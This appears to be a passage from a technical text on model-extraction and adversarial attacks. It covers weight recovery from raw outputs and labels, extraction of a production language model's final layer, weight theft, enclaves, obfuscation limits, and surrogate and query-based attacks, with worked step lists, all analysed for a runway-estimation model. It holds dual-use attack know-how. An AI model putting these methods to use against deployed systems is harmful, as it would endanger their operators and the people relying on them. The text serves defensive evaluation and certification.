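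With many neurons, the attacker also has to work out which side of its kink each neuron is active on. The functions max(0, u) and max(0, −u) bend at the same place and by the same amount. They differ only by u, a linear term that could also come from other neurons. A layer of 256 neurons therefore has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and recover the second layer the same way.

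Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this principle to extract a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about three million (2²¹·⁵) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to submit any input and see the raw output, and the network had to use 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues considered only the assumption of a piecewise linear activation function fundamental.

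Valentin's runway model reports a distance and an angle instead of a class, so an attacker who can read its estimates in full sees something close to the raw output. But an attacker who can only hold pictures in front of its camera can't control the input precisely enough to locate a kink. They would first have to find a way to feed numbers directly to the model.

### How far extraction scales

The 2020 method searched through the possible signs, so its running time rose exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time solution, whose running time grows as a power of the network's size, and demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this experiment assumed the attacker already had the absolute values of the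 weights. In practice, methods for finding those values had failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues' first complete attack handled eight layers, but with only eight neurons in each. It recovered almost all the weights and kept the relative error within 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

All of this requires raw outputs. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't observe a change of slope, but can use the decision boundary instead. The boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed that these bends contain enough information to recover the weights. They applied the method to an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 52% accuracy.

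That figure comes from a proof of concept. When Carlini and colleagues attacked each layer, they assumed they already had the earlier layers exactly. To save time, they also calculated gradients from the model itself and left out a sorting step that would have taken weeks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) raises a deeper objection, which is that some neurons in trained networks are active for practically every input, so the attacker never sees them switch. Even one such neuron can block progress to the next layer, and the number of queries needed to catch it switching grows exponentially with depth. To get around this, Ito and colleagues infer the missing weights from their effect on the following layer. Their copy then gives the right answer as long as those neurons stay active.

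Later work relies on fewer shortcuts. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks using only their output labels, with no access to their internals. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't measure how well they agree on pictures.

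Most image models use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, from its output labels alone. Recovering the roughly 2,550 kernel weights took nearly 13 hours and about 2.1 billion queries. Keeping the architecture secret may not help much either. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, found that the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the size and spacing of the kernels. They identified the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, with a few extra queries.

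The query counts show what this would mean for someone with a device that processes ten images a second, the speed assumed earlier for Valentin's attacker:

| Attacker's aim | Queries | Time at ten per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fool an undefended ResNet-50 with Square Attack | 401 on average | 40 seconds |
| Extract the 100,000-parameter digit classifier from raw outputs | 3 million | 3.4 days |
| Extract LeNet-5's convolutional layers from raw outputs | 164 million | 6 months |
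| Extract the same layers from labels alone | 2.1 billion | 6.6 years |

The targets differ, and faster hardware or several devices would shorten the attacks. But ResNet-50 was by far the quickest to fool, even though it is much larger than the other networks. An attacker who wants a few adversarial examples has little reason to extract the exact parameters first. Extraction makes more sense for someone who wants the model itself, or who can query one copy freely and must then fool another on the first try.

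Developers have tried to make extraction harder by giving less precise answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs (2016)* tested attacks on simpler models with rounded confidence values. Rounding to two or three decimal places weakened an attack that solved equations for the parameters, but the attack still worked far better than one that used only labels. Rounding made no difference for regression trees. Label-only attacks have since shown that coarse outputs make extraction harder but do not prevent it.

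Another defence trains the network so that its neurons have similar weights, which makes it hard to tell which kink belongs to which neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes this as the only defence researchers still believed effective against such attacks, then shows that an attacker who knows about it can adapt and defeat it.

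### The last layer of a production language model

These methods don't work on large language models, because those models take text instead of freely adjustable numbers, contain components that the attacks can't handle, return outputs of limited precision and are vastly larger. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started with the final layer instead of the first.

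A language model scores every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal vector of length h, the model's width, by a matrix with one row for each token. The vocabulary is usually many times larger than h. Suppose h is 2 and there are five tokens. Each answer then consists of five scores but is a mixture of the matrix's two columns, so any third answer is a combination of two earlier ones. An attacker can learn h by collecting answers until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The same answers also reveal the matrix, except for an unknown h × h transformation.

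Commercial services returned only a few probabilities at a time. However, they also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens, and by combining the two features Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full set of scores. They attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, including these four:

| Model | Width | Queries for the final layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 20 million | $4 |
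| babbage | 2,048 | under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (two versions) | withheld at OpenAI's request | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI confirmed that the recovered widths were correct. For the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, the researchers measured the width, which cost $200 for one and $800 for the other, but did not extract the layer. They deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several measures, including a ban on using the two features in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

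The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend it or any immediate practical use for what they had recovered. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) shows how to extract the weights of a component found in many language models, but only when that component is isolated from the rest of the model. In a deployed model, the layers before and after it would keep an attacker from directly accessing its inputs and outputs.

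### Theft and publication of weights

Someone who steals the weights from the developer gets an exact copy without querying the model. They need a way into the developer's systems, such as an employee's login, a software flaw or a willing insider, and a way to get the file out. Limiting outgoing data can help protect the largest language models, because their weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. It is less effective for small models, such as an image classifier with 25 million parameters, which takes up only about 100 megabytes.

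The think tank RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who look for easy opportunities;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state cyber organisations;
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those organisations.

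RAND wrote the levels for developers of frontier AI models, who keep the weights on their own computers. One of its main recommendations is to gather all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A manufacturer that sells devices with the model inside can't do this, since every sale gives a customer another copy. Even if the manufacturer's headquarters has excellent security, an attacker could buy a second-hand device and extract the weights from it.

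Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any attacker can download them, and the developer can't undo the release. Weights shared with a limited group can also become public. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating publicly. A company that never publishes its own model may also be partly exposed, because developers often start from a published model and train it further for their own task. An attacker can download the same published model and use it as a surrogate.

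### Enclaves and split models

A secure enclave addresses the main weakness of encryption at rest by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside isolated memory, where the hardware prevents the operating system from reading them. The developer can also withhold the key until the device proves that it is running the right program in a genuine enclave. The isolation doesn't stop physical leakage through the power the chip draws while it multiplies.

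Even a perfect enclave leaves the device's owner with unlimited inference access, so the owner can still run inference-only attacks and make as many queries as an extraction attack needs.

Enclaves are slower than the graphics processors that normally run neural networks, so some designs put only part of the model inside and leave the rest on the ordinary processor. The amount of protection depends on which part is inside. If the enclave holds only the last layer, and that layer takes 512 numbers as input, the attacker can read those numbers as they enter. Each output depends on 512 weights and a bias, so if the enclave returns raw outputs, 513 suitable queries give enough linear equations to solve for every weight and bias in the layer. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on a similar arrangement, in which the earlier part of a language model was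 public and only its final layer was secret.

Hiding the early layers instead exposes their outputs. This makes the hidden part much easier to extract, because it is a short network with many visible outputs rather than a deep one with few. The exposed layers are also useful to an attacker who hasn't extracted the hidden ones. Suya and colleagues describe transfer attacks that disturb a model's intermediate values instead of its final answer, since these values may be more similar across models. A split design therefore needs its own security test, and the proportion of parameters inside the enclave is a poor measure of its security.

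### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

A developer without an enclave can try obfuscation, which means scrambling the program to hide how it works while keeping it runnable. In the ideal version, which cryptographers call black-box obfuscation, anyone holding the scrambled code could learn no more from it than from submitting inputs and reading outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

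Barak and colleagues' proof uses two programs. The first returns a secret string β when it receives a secret password α, and zeros for any other input. The second takes a program as input, runs it on α and reports whether the output is β. Someone who can only query the first program can't tell it from a program that always returns zeros without guessing α. Someone who has its code, however scrambled, can tell by feeding that code to the second program. Any working version of the code therefore reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues then merged the two into a single program that no method can obfuscate.

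For neural networks, the theorem means that a supplier can't truthfully claim to have a tool that perfectly hides any program. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the claim would be false even if limited to simple network-like programs, because some shallow circuits of threshold units, which resemble basic neural networks, can't be obfuscated. But these circuits are specially constructed. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can recover the weights of a particular runway model from its scrambled code, or that scrambling doesn't slow an attacker down. It also doesn't apply to enclaves, where the hardware keeps the attacker from getting the code.

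The proof also leaves room for weaker guarantees, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same function. Cryptographers have proposed candidate constructions for it. This would hide how the developer wrote the model, but an attacker may still be able to work out the weights from the function itself. As Liu and colleagues recount, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that for networks with sigmoid activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the outputs determine the architecture and the weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. Such weights are therefore protected only by the amount of computation needed to recover them.

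Even perfect black-box obfuscation would leave the attacker with inference access, meaning the ability to run inputs through the model and see the outputs. The 2020 extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues used only this access, and it was designed for a setting that includes obfuscated models released to the public.

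## Restricting access to the training data

An attacker who cannot recover a hidden model can train their own and attack that instead. Training it requires data, so Valentin would restrict access to the training data, though he expects this to protect the model only partially. The degree of protection depends on whether the attacker needs the developer's own files, similar data from elsewhere, or hardly any data.

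### The steps of a transfer attack

Suppose an attacker wants to mislead the runway model but can neither inspect it nor run it beforehand. They could proceed as follows:

1. Collect runway photographs and record the camera's true position and heading for each.
2. Train a surrogate to estimate position and heading from the photographs.
3. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate.
4. Present the result to the target by altering the scene or the camera's feed.

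PGD exploits any weakness in the surrogate, including those the target doesn't share, so attackers look for perturbations that work under many conditions. Suya and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as attacking a group of surrogates at once, transforming the image at random before computing each gradient, or combining gradients from several steps.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop refining an adversarial example. In tests by Suya and colleagues, the examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success rate against the target often kept rising long afterwards. Running one method for longer raised its success rate at making an image classifier output a chosen class from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against a model trained to resist attack, another method's success rate peaked after about ten steps and then fell, while its results on the surrogate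 were still improving. Suya and colleagues know of no reliable measurement on the surrogate that shows when to stop. An attacker with inference access can instead test the example on the target.

Success also depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Almost all the attacks that Suya and colleagues tested had success rates close to 100% against ordinary models under a generous limit of 16/255, but the rate could fall below 60% when they halved the limit to 8/255.

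### Why one example can fool several models

In the three-input example, the attack on the surrogate also fooled the target because the two models' weights had the same signs. Separately trained models might be similar in this way because they learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues developed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

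They consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature φ as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, so that E[y·φ(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has chosen the most harmful permitted perturbation:

E[ min_δ y·φ(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose one feature is always 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. A second feature is always 1 or −1, but its sign matches the class only 90% of the time. If the attacker can shift either feature by 0.15, the average of the label times the feature (y·φ) falls from 0.1 to −0.05 for the first feature, which then indicates the wrong class every time. For the second feature, the average falls only from 0.8 to 0.65. Training for accuracy on ordinary images favours the first feature, because it is never wrong on them. Other models trained on similar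 data would rely on it too, so a perturbation that reverses it would fool them all.

To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network designs that learned most from these pictures were the most easily fooled by adversarial examples transferred from the original network.

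Nakkiran challenged this account in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore come from the quirks of a single network. But an example that fools only one network is useless for a transfer attack, so Ilyas and colleagues may still be right about the examples that transfer.

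This explanation weakens the case for keeping training data secret as a defense. If the fragile features are common to runway images in general, an attacker can learn them from any sufficiently large and similar collection, without the developer's own files.

### Using queries to improve a surrogate

Attackers who can query the target don't need a labelled dataset, because the target will label their images for them. Papernot and colleagues showed this in 2017 with an attack on classifiers that they could reach only through online services. The attacker starts with a small set of images, asks the target for their classes and trains a first surrogate. They then make a new image from each existing one by moving it in the direction in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest:

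x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)).

F_c is the surrogate's output for c, the class the target assigned to x, and λ sets the step size. The attacker labels the new images by querying the target, retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set and repeats the process. The new images show the attacker how the target's labels change in directions that strongly affect the surrogate's output. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

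Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate model to make adversarial examples, and a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack also worked, though somewhat less well, when they started from digits they drew by hand. They didn't need the training data, but classifying handwritten digits is a simple task, and Suya and colleagues note that this way of building surrogates fails on complex image classification.

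Later hybrid attacks usually start with a surrogate that already works and use queries to correct its mistakes. An attacker may use the surrogate to find a good starting point for a query-based attack or to choose search directions. They may also use the target's outputs to retrain the surrogate or to adjust the weights of several surrogates.

Suya and colleagues tested one of the simplest combinations. For each image, they made an adversarial example using four surrogates, tried it on the target, and ran Square Attack, the random search described earlier, only if that example failed. The combination succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries. Square Attack alone also succeeded on every image but needed 2,317 queries, and a more elaborate hybrid needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

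A surrogate reduces the number of queries about twentyfold, but how much this helps depends on the attacker's circumstances. At ten images a second, Valentin's attacker would need about four minutes for 2,317 queries without a surrogate and 12 seconds for 117 with one, so depriving them of it would hardly matter. If an online service blocked each account after 500 queries, the same difference could decide whether the attack succeeded.

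### Surrogates when the target returns only a label

Savings are harder to achieve when the target returns only a class, because most small changes to an image have no visible effect on its answer. One solution is ray search. The attacker picks a direction θ and moves away from the original image x until the target's answer changes. The distance travelled is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ fools the target.

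The attacker wants the direction with the smallest g(θ). They can measure g by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary, and about ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval's original length. But estimating how g changes in many directions this way would take a large number of queries.

An earlier method, Sign-OPT, gets a rougher answer from a single query. The attacker tilts θ slightly towards a random direction u and moves the same distance as before. If the target still gives the correct class, the boundary is farther away in the new direction and the tilt was bad; otherwise, the tilt was good. The attacker estimates the gradient of g by combining many such answers.

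Most random directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the estimate is poor. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate how poor. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a right angle. For an image with d values and q random directions,

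E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With 200 directions, the typical γ (the square root of this average) is only about 0.03.

In their method, Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues replace one random direction with a direction computed on a surrogate, which costs no queries. They then measure g on the target along the surrogate's direction, so that a misleading surrogate gets little weight. If the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient is α, the formula becomes

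E[γ²] = α² + (1 − α²)/(d − 1) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1).

Even a weak surrogate with α = 0.1 raises the typical γ from about 0.03 to 0.10. In theory, any α above roughly 0.002 improves the estimate for an image of this size.

Ma and colleagues report the benefit as smaller perturbations for the same number of queries. The table gives the average l₂ distance between the original and adversarial images for attacks on ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier:

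| Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| One | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Five | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

An attack counts as successful when its image is within √(0.001d) of the original, where d is the number of values in the image. For these images, that distance is about 12.3, the same as changing every value by about eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale. With one surrogate, the attacker got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than in 10,000 without one.

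The first surrogate, ResNet-50, was a close relative of the target, and results on other targets show how much that similarity matters. Against Swin Transformer, which has a different kind of architecture, adding ResNet-50 reduced the average distance at 2,000 queries from 53.4 to only 39.4, but adding ConViT, also a transformer, brought it down to 18.0. Against another transformer, ViT, an attacker with only ResNet-50 did slightly better than one with no surrogate at 2,000 queries and slightly worse at 10,000. Measuring g along the surrogate's direction takes extra queries, which may not be worthwhile if the surrogate is a poor match.

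*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, so that each step also uses information from earlier ones. Against the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4, the attack with two surrogates reached an average distance of 9.9 in 2,000 queries. Without surrogates, it needed 10,000 queries to reach 9.3, so the surrogates saved nearly four fifths of the queries.

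All these figures are for untargeted attacks. When Xu and colleagues required the attack to produce a particular wrong class and allowed 20,000 queries, the version that did best on both targets used no surrogates and searched a smaller set of directions. Denying the attacker access to surrogates would not have weakened that version.

### What happens when the data don't match

Most of these experiments trained the surrogate models on ImageNet, the same public dataset used to train the targets. Keeping the training data secret would help most if attacks were much weaker when the surrogates were trained on different data.

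Suya and colleagues classify an attacker's data by how much its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data. Complete overlap means the attacker has the same data, or different samples from the same distribution. Partial overlap means the two distributions share some kinds of image or some classes, and no overlap means they share neither. For the runway model, photographs from the same airports and a similar camera would come close to complete overlap, even if the attacker shot all of them. Published landing images such as those in LARD 2.0 might overlap partly, and pictures of household objects might not overlap at all.

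Suya and colleagues report that attacks with partial overlap do better than attacks with none, and that removing a high overlap can greatly weaken an attack. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) for the second claim, but that paper's results are less clear than the claim suggests.

Richards and colleagues trained pairs of models, a surrogate and a target, and varied how many classes the two had in common. Within the common classes, they also varied the proportion of training images that both models had seen, from none to all. Every model had the same amount of training data, and both models in a pair had the same architecture. The attacker ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD on the surrogate and never queried the target. Richards and colleagues measured success as the resulting fall in the target's accuracy, and calculated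 how closely it followed each kind of overlap:

| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose in a straight line with overlap, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap increased. Every number in the middle column would be clearly positive if withholding files reliably weakened attacks, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks succeeded more often when the models shared no images than when they shared all of them. On Mini-ImageNet, sharing images generally helped the attacks, yet success reached 35% with half the classes and three quarters of the images in common and was lower in all the neighbouring combinations. Richards and colleagues could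 not explain these patterns.

A correlation also doesn't show how much an attack gains from a given increase in overlap. When the two models shared every class but no images, both still learned from samples of the same dataset, which Suya and colleagues would call complete overlap. The middle column therefore tests whether an attacker needs the developer's exact files, but not what happens when the attacker has only a different kind of picture. The perturbations were also large. Their limit was 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so fainter attacks might depend more on overlap.

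Richards and colleagues found a more consistent effect on predictability. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the results of repeated attacks varied more when the models had less in common. This matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt. They give the example of a patient who tries to get drugs by fooling a hospital system that judges pain from facial expressions. The patient can't test the system beforehand and doesn't know which categories of pain it uses, and a failed attempt may alert the staff.

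The attacker can reduce this uncertainty. Richards and colleagues modified PGD so that it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, computes a step, and averages the result over 100 such selections. The perturbation then doesn't depend on any particular class being present in the target. This removed almost all the variation due to class overlap, and success rose steadily with the share of images that the two training sets had in common. An attacker can also test the attack beforehand by dividing their own data between a surrogate and a mock target that share no images and few classes. Richards and colleagues suggest using the success rate in this unfavourable case as a lower bound for the real attack. This assumes that the real target's data resemble the attacker's, which is harder to check when the target's data are secret.

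### Attacks with few, unrelated or no images

An attacker may have too few images to train an ordinary surrogate. In 2020, Li, Guo and Chen showed that a few dozen could be enough for an attack, without any queries or pretrained model. They trained small networks to turn each image into a typical example of its group, then looked for perturbations that disrupted this. Their adversarial examples reduced the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system to 15.40%, about the same as examples made on a large pretrained face-recognition model. The images had to come from the same domain as the target's task. Suya and colleagues class attacks like this as having complete overlap but insufficient data, and point out that researchers seldom measure how success changes with less data. The smallest useful dataset is therefore unknown for most attacks.

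Other attackers use pictures unrelated to the target's training data. Naseer and colleagues (2019) trained a network to generate perturbations using paintings, cartoons or medical scans, and the perturbations fooled ImageNet classifiers in up to about 99% of cases. But they trained the network to fool a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, the same collection the target classifiers had learned from.

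Xu and colleagues provide something close to a test of whether public models can make up for a withheld dataset, although they did not design it as one. One of their targets was CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. OpenAI published the model but not the pictures. Xu and colleagues attacked it through its labels alone, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, and used the same pair against Swin Transformer, an ImageNet classifier. The figures are average l₂ distances, so lower is better for the attacker:

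| Target | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | none | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| CLIP | none | 47.4 | 24.0 |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 18.7 | 8.4 |

The surrogates reduced the distance by 70% for Swin and 61% for CLIP at 2,000 queries, and by 55% and 65% at 10,000. They raised the share of successful attacks on CLIP from 16.2% to 48.7% at 2,000 queries, and from 30.7% to 78.8% at 10,000. CLIP was harder to attack overall, but the surrogates helped about as much as they did against Swin. Ordinary public models were therefore useful to the attacker even though CLIP's training dataset was unpublished. However, the two targets differ in more than their data, and the test images came from ImageNet, which suited the surrogates. A runway model would be harder to attack this way if nobody had published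 a good model for a similar task.

An attacker who has no images can use a second network, called a generator, to create them. The target labels these images, and the attacker uses the labels to improve both the generator and the surrogate. This data-free extraction takes many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million for a CIFAR-10 model, which would take more than four and a half days at ten images a second. They also found one attack that needs no data, surrogate or queries. It alters the coarse and fine detail of the image.

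Even when the developer withholds the training data, an attacker can use the target model's answers to reconstruct representative examples of it, which is called a model inversion attack. Suya and colleagues suggest alternating inversion with extraction, so that better examples improve the surrogate, which then helps to recover better examples. They didn't test this, and expect it to take a very large number of queries.

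Keeping the training data secret is thus easiest to justify against an attacker who can't query the target, finds no suitable public model and can't easily collect similar images. A manufacturer's X-ray images of its own machine parts might meet these conditions. Anyone can photograph runways, so keeping a runway dataset secret would mainly force the attacker to take and label their own photographs, and leave them less sure that the attack would work.

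### What secrecy costs

A private dataset is harder for outsiders to check. An auditor who has only the finished model can measure its errors on new images but can't easily discover that the developer mislabelled one airport or included no pictures taken in snow.

An independent certifier could not run some of Valentin's own certification tests without the training data. One test looks for feature collapse, in which a model treats unfamiliar inputs as if they were familiar. For a variable such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the tester removes the images with the largest and smallest 10% of values and retrains the model on the rest, so the certifier would also need the means to retrain it. The tester then finds the range that contains 98% of the model's internal values for the remaining images. At most 2% of the removed images may fall within that range. In another test,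 someone must inspect by hand the training images on which several versions of the model disagree, and find out why they disagree.

A developer can give a certifier confidential access to the training data without releasing it to the public. The certifier can then still audit the data, but it becomes another organisation that could leak the files, and a leaked dataset is as hard to replace as leaked parameters. Other researchers still can't reproduce the model or test whether a different training method would have made it safer. Public datasets let them compare methods on the same images, but an attacker can use those images too.

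Some laws limit how much a developer may conceal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets. Neither law requires them to release the data itself, and neither was written for a specialised runway model. The AI Act also entitles authorities to see the training data of high-risk systems where they need it, though aircraft mostly fall under separate aviation rules. A published summary can still help an attacker if it names a public dataset, because they can download that dataset or look for a model already trained on it.

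## How attacks work with inference access alone

An attacker with no surrogate and no training data can still query the model. They learn more from each answer if the model returns confidence values rather than only a class.

### Working out the gradient from scores

Suppose the attacker knows that the three-input model is linear and can see its score, but doesn't know its weights. Four queries are enough to find them:

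| Input submitted | Score returned |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 |

The first score is the model's constant term, and subtracting it from the other three gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker can now calculate the same perturbation as someone who had read the weights from a file. If the model returned a probability calculated from the score, the attacker would first have to convert it back to the score.

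A deep network isn't linear, but the same method measures its slope around a particular image. The attacker changes one input value by a small step h and divides the change in the score by h:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ ( s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x) ) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for all the others. This is the finite-difference method, and it takes n + 1 queries for n inputs. A 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,529 queries, or more than four hours at ten images a second. That produces one gradient, and PGD needs a new one at every step.

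Later attacks save queries by changing every pixel at once in a random direction. Mahmood and Rathbun describe one called ZO-NGD (zeroth-order natural gradient descent), which uses an estimate of this form:

∇s(x) ≈ (1/R) · Σⱼ [ ( s(x + μuⱼ) − s(x) ) / μ ] · uⱼ.

Here u₁ to u_R are the random directions and μ is a small step. The attacker weights each direction by how fast the score rises along it, then averages the results. In the three-input model, the score rises at a rate of 3.5 along (1, −1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, 1, −1), so the estimate from these two directions is (2, −1.5, 1.5). The true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Two of the sizes are wrong, but FGSM needs only the signs, which are all correct. A different pair of directions could have given a wrong sign.

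An attacker who tests far fewer directions than there are pixels gets a poor estimate of the gradient, but can still make gradual progress by taking a step and estimating again. The ZO-NGD attack fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 97% of images with an l_∞ limit of 0.05 and an average of 582 queries. Computing one complete finite-difference gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image would take 268,204 queries.

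### Random search

An attacker can also skip the gradient altogether, make random changes and keep those that help. Take the three-input model at (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), where the score is 0.5 and the attacker may move each input by 0.15:

1. They raise all three inputs, and the score becomes 0.725.
2. They lower x₁ instead of raising it. The score drops to 0.125, so they keep the change.
3. They lower x₂ as well. The score goes up to 0.425, so they undo this change.
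4. They lower x₃. The score is −0.025, and the model answers B.

Square Attack applies this idea to images. Under an l_∞ limit of ε, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value in a stripe up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel in it to ε above or below the original, and submits the result. It keeps the square if this reduces the margin

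f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′),

which is the score of the correct class y minus the score of its strongest rival. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded. Squares work well because convolutional networks react strongly to them.

According to Suya and colleagues, random search is the most effective known approach when the perturbation has a fixed size limit, especially in the l_∞ norm, while gradient estimates work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation. Random search also works on models without a usable gradient.

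Published query counts for the same attack can differ a lot. For Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, Mahmood and Rathbun list an average of 73 queries and a success rate of 100%, taken from the paper that introduced the attack. The later reinforcement-learning study cited above reported 401 queries for the same attack, architecture and limit. Different trained weights, test images or attack settings could explain the gap, so a query count from a single paper is only a rough guide.

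Score-based attacks work particularly well against Valentin's runway model because its estimates change gradually as the image changes. An attacker who can read the estimates can use their error as the score. Withholding confidence values would not remove this feedback, because the model must still output the estimates for the aircraft to use.

### Finding the decision boundary from labels

If the three-input model returned only a class, an attacker running the random search above would see A, A, A and B, and could not tell from the first three answers which changes had helped. A label is informative only near the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary first.

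In the three-input model the boundary is a plane, and three points determine a plane. The attacker can find each point by taking one input from each class and repeatedly halving the interval between them:

- With x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0.2, the model answers B at x₁ = 0 and A at x₁ = 0.5. The boundary is at x₁ = 0.25.
- With x₁ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.2, the model answers A at x₂ = 0.4 and B at x₂ = 1. The boundary is at x₂ = 0.9.
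- With x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 1, the model answers B at x₁ = 0 and A at x₁ = 0.5. The boundary is at x₁ = 0.05.

The attacker needs about 30 queries to find the three points, at about ten each, plus five to check the classes at the ends of the intervals. The score is zero at all three points. Between the first and the second, x₁ rises by 0.25 and x₂ by 0.5, and their effects on the score must cancel, so the second weight is −½ times the first. Between the first and the third, x₁ falls by 0.2 and x₃ rises by 0.8, so the third weight is a quarter of the first. The weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.5. Their overall scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect the predicted class or the attack.

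An attack on a deep network can't map the whole boundary, so it works on one small part at a time:

1. Find any input that the model misclassifies, for instance by adding heavy noise to the original image x.
2. Locate the boundary on the line between x and that input by binary search.
3. Estimate which change of direction would bring the boundary closer to x.
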